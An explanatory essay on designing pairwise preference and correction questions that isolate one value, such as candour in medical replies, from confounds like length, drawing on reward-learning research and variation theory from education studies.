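# Designing Preference and Correction Questions That Isolate One Value

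## What a preference answer says and what it leaves open

Preference learning is a family of methods that use people's choices to work out what they want. A person compares two options and picks one. A computer program then adjusts a scoring function until the options people pick tend to score higher than those they pass over. Chatbot developers use these scores to train their systems, and roboticists use them to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, list higher-stakes uses, including deciding who should receive a donated kidney and how to share food among food banks. Comparisons are popular largely because people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to grade either one on a calibrated scale.

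However, two options usually differ in several respects at once, and a bare choice does not show which difference mattered. Someone who wants to learn about one value (the target value) must therefore design the question, or query, so that the other differences cannot explain the answer. The arithmetic that turns a single answer into an estimate of what somebody wants shows this difficulty most clearly.

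### From a choice to a set of weights

Suppose a patient asks an AI system how long to wait before swimming after cataract surgery. Reply B gives one month. Reply A gives the same figure, adds that surgeons disagree about it, and is fifty words longer. A researcher shows someone both replies and asks which is better.

The researcher first describes each reply by its features, which are measurable ways the replies can differ. The two features in this example are candour about uncertainty, counted as the number of statements that mark something as unsettled, and length, counted in units of fifty words. The researcher then subtracts B's features from A's to get the difference vector, which has one number per feature. Reply A has one more statement marking something as unsettled and is fifty words longer, so the difference vector is (1, 1).

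The usual next step is to assume that the person's overall liking for a reply, its reward, is a weighted sum:

reward = (weight on candour × candour) + (weight on length × length)

A large weight means the person cares a lot about the feature, and a negative weight means they want less of it. A function like this, fitted to people's answers, is a reward model. The reward models behind chatbots are typically neural networks without a list of features, but the problem is easy to see in the linear form, and much robotics work uses that form directly.

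People are not perfectly consistent, so the weights can only fix the odds of a choice. The standard formula for those odds is the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) call this the predominant approach in the field. In *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, Li and Xu (2026) trace one justification for it through the economics literature. It assumes that a person judges each option by its reward plus a random disturbance, drawn anew each time, and chooses the option with the larger total. If the disturbances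 follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a roughly bell-shaped curve, this gives exactly the logistic formula.

The formula depends only on the difference in reward between the two options. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, this difference equals the weights multiplied by the difference vector, and a feature on which the options match contributes zero. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate this with a simulated robot crossing a room. Both routes reach the goal, but only one crosses a rug. A person who picks the route around the rug rules out every reward function on which crossing it is good, but the choice gives no information about how much the person wants the robot to reach the goal.

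Preference answers cannot fix the zero point or the scale of the reward scores, however good the data. Pukdee and colleagues note that adding a constant to every reward changes no choice, so the scores have no natural zero. Li and Xu show that doubling every weight along with the size of the random disturbance leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A weight of 1 on candour may therefore belong to someone who cares a great deal about it but answers carelessly, or to someone who cares moderately and answers with care. The data measure the weight relative to choice consistency, meaning how reliably a person's answers follow their underlying preferences.

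### Two people with the same answers

Suppose Mira has weights (1, −0.5), so she values candour and prefers shorter replies, while Tom has weights (0, 0.5), so he is indifferent to candour and prefers longer replies. For the pair with difference vector (1, 1), the reward difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for Mira and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 for Tom, so both choose reply A 62% of the time.

The answers to this pair give the researcher no way to tell who values candour. Length is a confound, a feature that changes along with the target value, so either could explain the answer. If the researcher adds fifty words of neutral detail to reply B, the replies match in length and the difference vector becomes (1, 0). Mira then chooses the candid reply 73% of the time and Tom 50%.

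| Difference in (candour, length) | Mira chooses A | Tom chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 62% | 62% |
| (2, 2) | 73% | 73% |
| (1, 0) | 73% | 50% |
| (1, −1) | 82% | 38% |

More answers to the original pair would not have separated the two weights. The observed share of A choices has a standard error of about five percentage points with a hundred answers to pairs of type (1, 1), and half a point with ten thousand. But the added precision applies only to the sum of the weights, 0.5, which infinitely many combinations share, including the extreme weights (5, −4.5). A stronger contrast does not help either, as the (2, 2) row shows. By comparison, fifty answers to pairs of type (1, 0) would produce about 37 candid choices from Mira and 25 from Tom, with chance variation of three or four either way.

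According to Li and Xu, if nothing else is known about the weights, a set of queries can recover all of them only if its difference vectors point in as many independent directions as there are features. Repeating a query improves precision along its direction but adds no new direction. Li and Xu's example uses two comparisons, equivalent to (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the table, which suffice for two features even though no option from one pair is compared with an option from the other. The (1, −1) pair separates Mira and Tom more than (1, 0) does, but on its own it gives only the difference between the two weights, whereas (1, 0) gives the weight on candour directly.

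When the condition fails, a fitting program can still return a number. Li and Xu describe a natural substitute for the true weights in such cases, which keeps only the part that the queries can detect. After any number of (1, 1) queries, the substitute for both Mira and Tom is (0.25, 0.25), the profile of someone who mildly likes both candour and length. This profile fits neither of them, yet the fitted weights predict their choices on such pairs perfectly. (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, from 2022, documents reward models that predicted unseen choices well but still rewarded poor behaviour.) Unanimous answers cause a different problem. If Mira picked the candid reply every time, the best-fitting weight would be infinite, and an assumption in the software would determine the size of any finite estimate.

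### Where the ambiguity comes from

Mira and Tom looked alike because the researcher's two options differed in several ways, and the researcher could tell them apart with a better pair. This source of ambiguity is the easiest to fix, but it can also affect a whole dataset, not just one query. *What's In My Human Feedback?* presents a method that separates the preferences a dataset can measure from the preferences annotators express. If every candid reply in a dataset is also long, the dataset cannot measure annotators' preference for candour separately from their preference for length.

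The people answering can also introduce confounds. Much preference data comes from users who type a request and then choose between two replies. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that a user's aims then influence both the request and the choice. An anxious patient may ask about complications and want reassurance, while a trainee surgeon asks about technique and wants every caveat. In the pooled data, the preference for candour then varies with the topic, and a reward model may learn to rely on the topic.

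A second source is attention, which a well-built pair cannot fully address. People have limited working memory and may weigh only some of the differences in front of them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, add this to the Bradley-Terry formula by multiplying each feature's contribution by the attention it receives. At zero attention, the person chooses as if the feature did not exist. Suppose Mira skims and misses the sentence about surgeons disagreeing. On the (1, 1) pair, she now chooses reply A 38% of the time and looks like someone who dislikes length. On the (1, 0) pair, she chooses it 50% of the time, as Tom does, although she values candour and he does not. Only the product of attention and weight enters the formula, so a weight of 1 with half attention gives the same choice probabilities as a weight of 0.5 with full attention. Separating them takes information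 from outside the choice, such as the person's own account of their reasons. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* that a comparison alone discards this information.

The third source is a feature missing from the model. Suppose the sentence about disagreement also makes reply A sound kinder, but the researcher's list omits warmth. A person who cares only about warmth, with a weight of 1, will choose A 73% of the time on a pair that the researcher has recorded as (1, 0). The fitted model attributes this whole effect to candour. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no Bradley-Terry model matches people's real choice probabilities, fitting one gives the closest match such a model can achieve, averaged over pairs according to how often each appears in the data. So which listed feature the effect of warmth is attributed to depends partly on which pairs the researcher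 collected.

Adding more features will not always fix this. Peng and colleagues describe someone who prefers a football to a basketball but does not care about bounciness, colour or size. The preference is for the object itself, and no weighted sum of its properties captures it. Flanigan and Si identify a deeper limit, which is that some preferences concern a system's behaviour as a whole. For example, a person might want an AI system to be as candid with elderly patients as with young ones, and no single pair of replies can satisfy or violate that wish. Flanigan and Si prove that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal the strongest priorities of this kind, even to a researcher who already suspects they exist.

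They also object to forcing a choice at all. Someone choosing between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag is indifferent, and someone choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers is torn, but a query that requires a choice records only the choice in both cases. In the running example, an indifferent person with weights (0, 0) and a torn person with weights (3, −3) each have a 50% chance of choosing either option in the (1, 1) pair. This is probably the lesser worry for a designer who wants to isolate one value, since a pair that differs in one respect gives people little reason to feel torn. It matters more when the query asks people to trade one value against another.

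### How a correction differs from a choice

A person can be asked to change a reply instead of choosing between replies. Jeon and colleagues treat both as picking an option from a set, but the sets differ. A comparison has two options, both on the screen, while a correction is chosen from every change the person could have made, and whoever interprets it has to guess what those changes were. A correction lets the person make an improvement that no researcher thought to offer, but a wrong guess about the alternatives leads to wrong conclusions about the reward.

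Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) show in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that an edit to a text can be read as a preference for the new version over the old, as an example of a good reply, and as a measure of how bad the draft was, since worse drafts need more editing. The edit is least reliable as an example of a good reply, because people often stop after fixing the worst sentence. The edited reply may therefore be better than the draft but still well short of what they want.

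Corrections can have the same confound. In a common robotics method, summarised in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the program shifts its weights in the direction in which the correction moved the features. If a person pushes a robot's path further from an object, the weight on distance from that object goes up. If someone corrects reply B by inserting fifty words explaining that surgeons disagree, candour and length each rise by one unit, and the same rule raises both weights equally. The original and corrected replies form another (1, 1) pair, this time created by the person. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) met this problem in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, where people's pushes on robot arms did not isolate what they were trying to change. They named the result "unintended learning".

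Doctors' edits to text close to the running example can also leave the reason for a change unclear. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered patients' questions about cataract surgery, partly by editing drafts from a language model. When the surgeons edited drafts directly, they changed 34 out of 144, and the average length of the changed replies fell from 356 characters to 264. In group discussions they complained about length, and one also called the AI "overly cautious and ambivalent", saying that a patient who asks about swimming should hear a definite no for the first month. Because deleting a hedge also shortens a reply, it would be hard for a program to tell from the edits alone whether a surgeon dislikes hedging or long replies.

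The 110 drafts that the surgeons left alone are harder still to interpret. One surgeon kept the advice that patients could wash their hair after a week because the draft was "not completely wrong", although he would have said two. Losey and colleagues model this by subtracting a penalty for the person's effort, so that people step in only when the improvement is worth the trouble. On that view, an untouched reply shows only that any faults the person noticed were too small to be worth fixing, not that the person approved of it. A choice between two replies avoids this difficulty because picking either one takes the same effort.

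## Naming the target value and finding what varies with it

A researcher who wants to know whether people value honesty in an AI system cannot enter "honesty" into a difference vector, because the word covers several things that can change separately. For example, a reply can be accurate but overconfident. The researcher first has to choose one of these things, such as accuracy, and define it precisely enough that two judges would give the same reply the same score. The researcher then has to find out what else tends to change when that score changes.

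### From a value word to a score

A scoring prompt in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the problem with a single honesty scale. The judge rates each reply from 1 to 5 on how well its confidence matches its correctness. A reply that declines to answer gets a 3, as does a confident reply with minor errors. The scale may work as an overall grade, but two replies with the same grade can differ in both expressed doubt and accuracy, and a difference in grade does not show which of the two changed.

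The cataract example uses a narrower feature, candour about uncertainty, and treats accuracy separately. Both replies give the same figure of one month, so they already match on accuracy. Counting statements that mark something as unsettled still requires a rule for unclear cases. "Surgeons disagree about this" clearly counts, but "you should probably wait a month" and "ask your surgeon first" are less clear, as is a claim that something is disputed when surgeons agree on it. One workable rule is to count every statement that tells the patient the answer is unknown, disputed or dependent on missing facts, even if the statement is false, and to ignore single softening words and referrals.

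To test the rule, two people score the same replies without seeing each other's scores. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two raters who agree on 92.5% of replies, and would agree on 49% by chance, have a kappa of about 0.85.

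Two raters for *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) coded the wording of language models' answers as hedged ("I think"), qualified ("likely") or assertive ("definitely"). Their kappa was only 0.498 at first, but after re-reading the written definitions and scoring the replies again, they agreed on all 359. Agreement is easier to reach on replies the raters have already seen, so a designer should repeat the check on new ones. Even with high agreement, a scale may not suit every purpose. This one also used "qualified" as the default for plain statements, so "wait a month" and "generally, wait a month" would get the same code.

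Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem in *HelpSteer2* with about 1,000 annotators. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after they settled edge cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the instructions are unclear. They also removed unreliable annotators and kept the three ratings that agreed best, so clearer definitions explain only part of the rise. Kappa for coherence reached only 0.387. Nearly all the replies were coherent, which left little variation for annotators to agree about. A feature that varies so little is also a poor target.

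A program can do the counting if people check a sample of its work. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) used fixed rules to sort answers into abstentions, hedges, confident correct answers and confident wrong ones. Two people then classified 560 of the answers without seeing the program's labels, each other's labels or the name of the model. Judges of preference pairs should likewise not know which reply people chose, since knowing could bias their scores.

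### Listing the candidates

A feature distorts the estimate for the target value only if it varies with the target and also affects people's choices. If candid replies were longer but nobody cared about length, the extra length wouldn't distort the estimate for candour. Warmth would mostly add noise if people cared about it but it varied independently of candour. The list of features to check should therefore start with things people are known to care about.

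Ready-made lists of features save some work. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 features in five groups: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studies a shorter list of length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. It turns each into something a program can measure, such as a count of tokens (words or pieces of words) for length and a yes-or-no check for list formatting. Vagueness needs particular care in a study of candour, because a reader may mistake a precise statement of doubt for a vague answer.

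People's own explanations are another source. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a keyword search of annotators' written justifications linked 49.4% of preferences to correctness, 49.5% to coherence and 31.2% to verbosity. But a list drawn from one group may not suit another. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares traits across three preference datasets on a scale where positive scores mean annotators favoured the trait. Politeness scores 0.14 and 0.15 in two datasets and 0.01 in the third, which comes from a public chatbot arena.

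None of this shows that a listed feature caused anyone's choice. In the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, annotators picked the reply with list formatting 65.5% of the time when the other reply had none. They may like lists, or the replies with lists may have been better in other ways.

### When an answer has a causal reading

Katarzyna Kobalczyk and Mihaela van der Schaar set out the conditions for telling such explanations apart in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They use the potential-outcomes framework, which statisticians apply to drug trials. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and the researcher sees only one of them. In preference learning, the "treatment" is a prompt x together with two replies, y and y′. For every possible prompt and pair of replies, each person has a potential answer L(x; y, y′), which is 1 if they would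 choose y and 0 if they would choose y′. The researcher sees only the answers to the questions that person was asked.

The researcher wants to know what share of all people would choose y. The data give the share among those who happened to see that question. Three assumptions make the two equal:

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

- Consistency: the recorded answer is the person's potential answer to the question they saw.
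- Unconfoundedness: which question a person sees is unrelated to how they would answer it.
- Positivity: every possible question has some chance of appearing.

Positivity cannot hold for raw text, since no dataset could cover every possible reply. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with two assumptions about latent features, which are features that someone has to infer from the text. Latent sufficiency means that the text affects a person's reward only through a certain set of these features. Latent positivity means that every combination of those features, in the prompt and in both replies, has some chance of occurring. If both assumptions hold, a researcher can predict the answer to a new question from answers to other questions with the same features.

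Latent positivity often comes close to failing. Complete answers usually need elaboration, so they are rarely concise. If people keep choosing complete answers, it is hard to tell from such data whether they also want long ones. Similarly, work-related prompts mostly get formal replies, which makes the effect of tone difficult to separate from that of topic.

The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. If the reward is a weighted sum, Li and Xu's weaker condition, that the difference vectors point in enough independent directions, is sufficient. The stronger condition protects against rewards that are not weighted sums. For example, people might value candour only in short replies, or want more concision in a summary than in a story.

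Unconfoundedness can fail when users write their own prompts, as the anxious patient and the trainee surgeon did earlier. A designer can prevent this by assigning prompts at random. Patients and surgeons will still have different tastes, but their aims will no longer determine what they see. If random assignment is impossible, the designer can record each person's group and analyse the groups separately. This requires every combination of features to occur within each group.

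### What correlated features do to a reward model

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the harm from weak latent positivity using UltraFeedback, a public dataset that includes scores for each reply's truthfulness and instruction-following. They determined the preferred reply in each pair with a known rule that weighted truthfulness at ¼ and instruction-following at ¾. They then built four training sets of 15,000 pairs each, which differed in how strongly the difference in truthfulness between the two replies correlated with the difference in instruction-following.

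The reward models received only the text and the computed choices. One test used new pairs with the same correlation as in training. The other used only pairs in which the more truthful reply followed the instructions less well.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, features opposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
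| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Opposed pairs are somewhat harder even with no correlation in training, where the gap is about five points (first row). The gap grows to about ten points at a correlation of 0.9. A developer who tested only on familiar pairs might miss the problem, because accuracy on those pairs falls by less than two points across the whole range. This is a realistic worry, since the correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63. A formula supplied the choices, so the experiment is evidence about how reward models learn, not about what people want.

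The reason lies in how few pairs set the two features against each other. If one reply is better on both, any positive weights predict the same choice. Only pairs in which each reply wins on one feature bear on which feature matters more. For normally distributed differences with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is:

share of opposed pairs = 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

This gives 50% of pairs at a correlation of 0, about 28% at 0.63 and 14% at 0.9.

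A second experiment simulated users who write their own prompts. It used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged one set of conversations for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for the opposite objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often a user's objective matched the type of prompt, from 50% of training examples (no confounding) to 100%, then tested the models on mismatched examples.

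Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a basic model that received the objective as an extra input. It scored 60.0% with no confounding and 54.9% with complete confounding. They also tested a model with a separate output for each objective, trained to discard information that gave the objective away. It scored 63.7% with no confounding, 58.9% when one training example in ten was mismatched, and 53.5% when none were, slightly below the basic model. Better training methods can make good use of a few informative examples but cannot replace missing ones, so they recommend controlling the features when collecting the data.

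### A working audit

A designer can check for these problems before asking anyone a question. The designer draws a random sample of reply pairs from the source that will supply the real queries, and judges score both replies in each pair on the target value and every listed feature. The designer then subtracts one reply's scores from the other's and computes the correlations among these differences across the sample. Correlations between the scores of single replies are less useful, because a choice depends on how the two replies differ.

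Suppose an audit of eight pairs of replies about cataract surgery finds the following differences. Length is again in units of fifty words, judges rate warmth on a short scale, and jargon is the number of technical terms.

| Pair | Candour | Length | Warmth | Jargon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
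| 6 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Which reply is A and which is B is arbitrary, and swapping them reverses every sign in the row. An ordinary correlation subtracts each column's average first, so its value would depend on this arbitrary order. A version that skips the subtraction avoids the problem:

r = sum of (candour × length) / √(sum of candour² × sum of length²)

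For candour and length, the products add up to 12 and each column's squares add up to 13, so r = 12/13, or 0.92. Candour's correlation with warmth is 0.25, and with jargon it is −0.12. With only eight pairs, correlations that small could easily be due to chance. A real audit would need at least a hundred pairs to bring the standard error down to about 0.1.

Length should be flagged because no pair changes candour while holding length fixed, and the more candid reply never has fewer words. Only pairs 5 and 7 fall off the diagonal. By a standard regression result, when two features have correlation r, estimating the weight on one of them as precisely as if they were uncorrelated takes roughly 1/(1 − r²) times as many answers. The multiple is 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6, 5.3 at 0.9 and almost seven for candour and length in the table. There is no natural cut-off, but a designer can use these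 multiples to decide whether to collect more answers or write better pairs.

Real features can be at least this strongly correlated. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.943 between correctness and helpfulness scores. If the differences between replies on these two scores were as strongly correlated, separating their effects would take about nine times as many answers as if the differences were uncorrelated.

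Checking columns two at a time can miss a dependence among three. Suppose each statement of doubt adds fifty words, each extra instruction adds another fifty, and the two vary independently by similar amounts. Length then has a correlation of only about 0.71 with each of them, yet any one of the three columns can be computed exactly from the other two. The designer can catch such cases by running a regression that predicts the target column from all the others. If the prediction is nearly perfect, the pairs cannot isolate the target.

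### Finding features that nobody listed

An audit covers only the features on the list. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, by Rajiv Movva and colleagues, presents a method for finding others. The method converts each reply in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. From these differences, a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds its input from a few active components, learns 32 components. Each represents a recurring kind of difference, and about four are active in a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a given component is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the replies. Another model applies that description to 300 new pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the description only if the results correlate with the component's activity.

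These steps need no preference answers, so a designer can run them before paying anyone to answer questions. Across seven datasets, an average of about 20 of the 32 components received a description that passed the check. In a dataset where some annotators had explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one active component, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive components.

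The method also shows that how replies differ depends on their source. Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave annotators the same instructions for starting conversations about values. PRISM drew its replies from 21 different models, and they differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment prompted a single model for four replies with diverse values, which differed more in content. A designer who compares replies from two different chatbots should therefore expect tone to vary along with candour.

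A final step estimates how each component relates to people's choices after controlling for length. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower. The likely confound was relevance, which a designer studying environmental values might not think to list. In the examples, people had asked for help with things like formal outfits or building a website, and the sustainability advice didn't address their requests. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

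A result from HH-RLHF is closer to the cataract example. Replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 points lower. This component combines candour with evasion, so we can't tell from the figure whether annotators disliked the uncertainty or the lack of an answer. A designer studying candour should add evasion to the list and make sure both replies answer the question.

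Movva and colleagues caution that their components correlate with choices but may not cause them. The numerical representations are also unlikely to capture whether a reply is correct. This is a serious gap for anyone studying honesty, and human judges still need to score accuracy separately.

Another approach is to ask people what matters to them, but they find this hard without something to compare. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with simulated robots, first asked five people to name the features relevant to a robot's task. None did better than chance. Two listed too many features because they were unsure what would affect the robot. The other three listed too few because they did not imagine how the scene might change. When asked about putting an object on a blue pan, they mentioned the colour but not that the target had to be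 a pan.

The remedy was a counterfactual demonstration. Suppose a robot trained on ceramic mugs crashes while fetching a glass one. The person demonstrates the correct movement, and the program searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot move in nearly the same way. It then shows the person the robot succeeding with a ceramic mug and asks whether the material should matter. (Related methods use demonstrations to detect features that a robot has learned badly, which bears more on corrections.)

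In a study with 20 people and 12 tasks each, participants identified the cause of the failure significantly more often after seeing the counterfactual. When the changed feature mattered to the task they had been given, they recognised this 79% of the time. They always answered first without the counterfactual, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the problem a second time. The search covers only features that the designer has supplied, such as shape and colour, so it can bring up a feature the person forgot but not one the designer never thought of.

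The same idea works for text. Before finalising the list, a designer could show a few people two versions of the cataract reply, one with the sentence about disagreement and one without, and ask what else seems different. If several say one version sounds kinder, warmth belongs on the list.

### When two features cannot be separated

A high correlation in the audit often reflects how people or chatbots usually write. The designer can write answers with the missing combinations, such as ones that are both complete and concise.

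Other features are tied together by their meaning. Telling the patient that surgeons disagree makes a reply less definite. If "definiteness" just means the absence of such statements, then making a reply more candid always makes it less definite by the same amount, and no pair of replies can separate candour from definiteness.

The simplest response is to merge the two features and report the result under an accurate name, such as "preference for stating disagreement, including any dislike of sounding less definite". If the designer needs only one of them, a narrower definition may help. For example, if "definite" means giving a clear instruction, then "Surgeons disagree, but do not swim for a month" is both candid and definite.

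A designer can also report a range. The original cataract pair fixes only the sum of the weights on candour and length, at 0.5. Assuming nobody likes extra length for its own sake, the weight on length is zero or negative, so the weight on candour is at least 0.5. That assumption would hold for Mira but not for Tom, who likes longer replies, so the designer should state it beside the estimate.

The remaining option is to collect information beyond the choice itself. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds short reasons to robotics comparisons, for example that the person chose a movement because it picks up the large box. In their work on pragmatic feature preferences, Peng and colleagues ask about individual features as well as whole examples. Either method could show whether someone minds the disagreement itself or the loss of a definite answer,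 if the person can tell the two apart. People often describe their own reasons inaccurately, so an estimate based on their statements is weaker than one based on pairs in which the features vary separately.

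## What studies of human learning show about contrasting examples

When two replies differ only in candour, the person choosing between them still has to notice the difference, and people often don't. Teachers have a similar problem when they want pupils to see one property of an example among many. Education researchers have tested changing that property while keeping everything else the same. This usually helps, though pupils learn in other ways too, and preference questions differ from lessons in ways that limit what a designer can borrow from teaching.

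### Variation theory

The Swedish education researcher Ference Marton developed variation theory, which holds that people come to notice a property by seeing it change while everything else stays the same. In *Meanings are acquired from experiencing differences against a background of sameness*, Marton and Pang (2013) call their method based on this idea contrast. They compare it with induction, the more common method of showing several examples that share the property but differ in other ways. For example, a parent points at three different dogs and says "dog" each time. A child who has never seen any other animal cannot tell from this whether the word means "dog" or "animal".

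Teachers in Hong Kong have used the theory to plan lessons. *Variation Theory and the Improvement of Teaching and Learning* (Lo, 2012) explains the theory's four patterns with classroom examples. The last column of the table below applies each pattern to the cataract replies.

| Pattern | What happens | Lo's example | Cataract version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | The property changes and the rest stays the same | A clean handkerchief beside a dirty one of the same colour and shape | The same reply with and without the statement that surgeons disagree |
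| Separation | The learner starts to see the property as something that can vary on its own | A brown chair and a red chair show that colour is separate from being a chair | The reader sees that replies with the same advice can be more or less candid |
| Generalisation | The property stays the same and the rest changes | Triangles of different sizes, colours and angles | Statements of doubt in replies about surgery, tax and car repairs |
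| Fusion | Several properties change together | Prices when supply and demand both shift | Replies that differ in both candour and length |

Lo's account of a lesson on fractions shows why fusion is needed. The pupils had compared fractions with the same denominator, then fractions with the same numerator, and did well on both. Interviewers then asked some of them to compare 3/4 with 5/8. Some said that 3/4 was larger because 4 is smaller than 8, which is the right answer for the wrong reason. Others said that 3/4 was smaller because 3 is smaller than 5. Each group had learned one rule and ignored its condition. A teacher who saw only the first group's answer would not have known how they reached it, and a bare preference choice has the same defect.

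### Tones, auctions and Chinese characters

In Cantonese, the pitch of a syllable affects its meaning. Speakers of languages without tones can often hear the difference between two tones played one after the other, but they aren't used to treating pitch as part of a word. In 2003, Ki and Marton tested two ways of teaching the same nine Cantonese words to non-native speakers. Each word paired one of three tones with one of three segments (a syllable's consonants and vowels). Learners worked with three words at a time, and for each word they heard, they chose its English equivalent.

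In one condition, the three words shared a tone and differed in their segments, while in the other they shared a segment and differed in tone. Marton and Pang report that learners became better at telling words apart by tone in the second condition, but they give no scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The advantage could arise because, when all three words have the same tone, a learner can get every answer right from the consonants and vowels alone and has no reason to listen to the pitch.

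However, a changing background can also help learners. *The effect of speech variability on tonal language speakers* (2018) starts from the finding that varied speech helps speakers of non-tonal languages learn tones. The two results are compatible if only the tone changes within each comparison and the voice changes between comparisons. A designer could similarly keep the topic fixed within each pair of replies and change it between pairs.

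Marton and Pang's own experiment grew out of disappointing economics lessons. Five classes of ten-year-olds in Hong Kong had taken part in auctions meant to teach them that price depends on both supply and demand. The share of pupils who understood this rose only from about 6% to 15% in four of the classes, but from 10% to 62% in the fifth, the only class in which the item for sale had stayed the same throughout. The researchers thought of the unchanged item as an explanation only after seeing the results, so they needed a separate experiment to test it.

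For that test, 78 pupils from one school played a computerised auction. Within each class, the researchers randomly assigned pupils to one of two versions of the game. The rounds were the same in both:

| Round | Money per pupil | Items for sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HK$400 | 9 |
| 2 | HK$200 | 9 |
| 3 | HK$200 | 7 |
| 4 | HK$400 | 6 |

Every item in the "same goods" version was a box of candy, while pupils in the "different goods" version bid for assorted snacks, then soft drinks, balls and decorations. The base prices were identical, so only the labels on the goods differed. Before and after the game, each pupil explained how they would set the price of a hot dog or a box of biscuits in the school shop.

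In the "same goods" group, the number of pupils who mentioned both supply and demand rose from 5 to 16 of 40, while in the other group it rose from 5 to 6 of 38. The gap afterwards was 24 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 43), so the advantage is probably real but could be small. It appeared even though both groups heard a five-minute summary at the end that stated the principle outright.

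The changing goods were also a confound, like length in the cataract replies. Each new round brought a new kind of product along with the new budget or number of items, so a pupil could attribute a change in price to the product. Many children already explain prices by the qualities of the product, as ten pupils in the "same goods" group did before the game began.

Lam and Tsui (2013) compared contrast and generalisation more directly in *Drawing on the variation theory to enhance students' learning of Chinese characters*. Most Chinese characters have one part that hints at the meaning and another that hints at the sound. In the character for "dissolve", the part for "water" is on the left and hints at the meaning. In the character for "cassock", the same part is only a fragment of the sound clue, so a reader should ignore it. Seven-year-olds often don't know when to ignore such a part.

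Lam and Tsui taught the same characters to 132 pupils in two schools. The contrast classes saw "dissolve" next to "cassock", so the water part stayed the same and its position changed. The generalisation classes saw "dissolve" next to a character with the part for "tree" on the left. In both, the left part gives a clue to the meaning. All the pupils then judged invented characters. On characters whose familiar part they should ignore, average accuracy rose from 55.4% to 85.8% in the contrast classes and from 54.5% to 71.5% in the generalisation classes. The contrast classes improved significantly more on two of the three types of item. Whole classes received one method or the other, so some of the gap may come from differences between the classes.

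The pairs were also imperfect because, as Lam and Tsui acknowledge, no real characters would let them move one part and keep the others the same. The characters for "dissolve" and "cassock" differ in several other parts, but the pupils benefited anyway. A designer who can't make two replies match in every other respect may still get a useful contrast, as long as the remaining differences don't affect people's choices.

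### Learning what stays the same

The generalisation classes also improved, by 17 percentage points, although the part's position never changed within their pairs. This is a problem for variation theory, which holds that learners must experience variation in a property to notice it. *On generalization and variation theory* (Lam, 2013) raises the general objection that some learners do learn a property that stays the same.

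One answer is that the contrast was there, but spread across pairs. The generalisation classes saw the water part on the left in one pair and elsewhere in another, and some pupils may have compared the two. Marton and Pang answer more broadly that learners can supply a missing contrast from their memory of earlier experiences. They accept that the link between the examples and what pupils learn is probabilistic. This makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher can't observe the comparisons pupils make in their heads. A designer needs only the weaker claim that people are more likely to notice a property if it changes in front of them while the rest stays the same.

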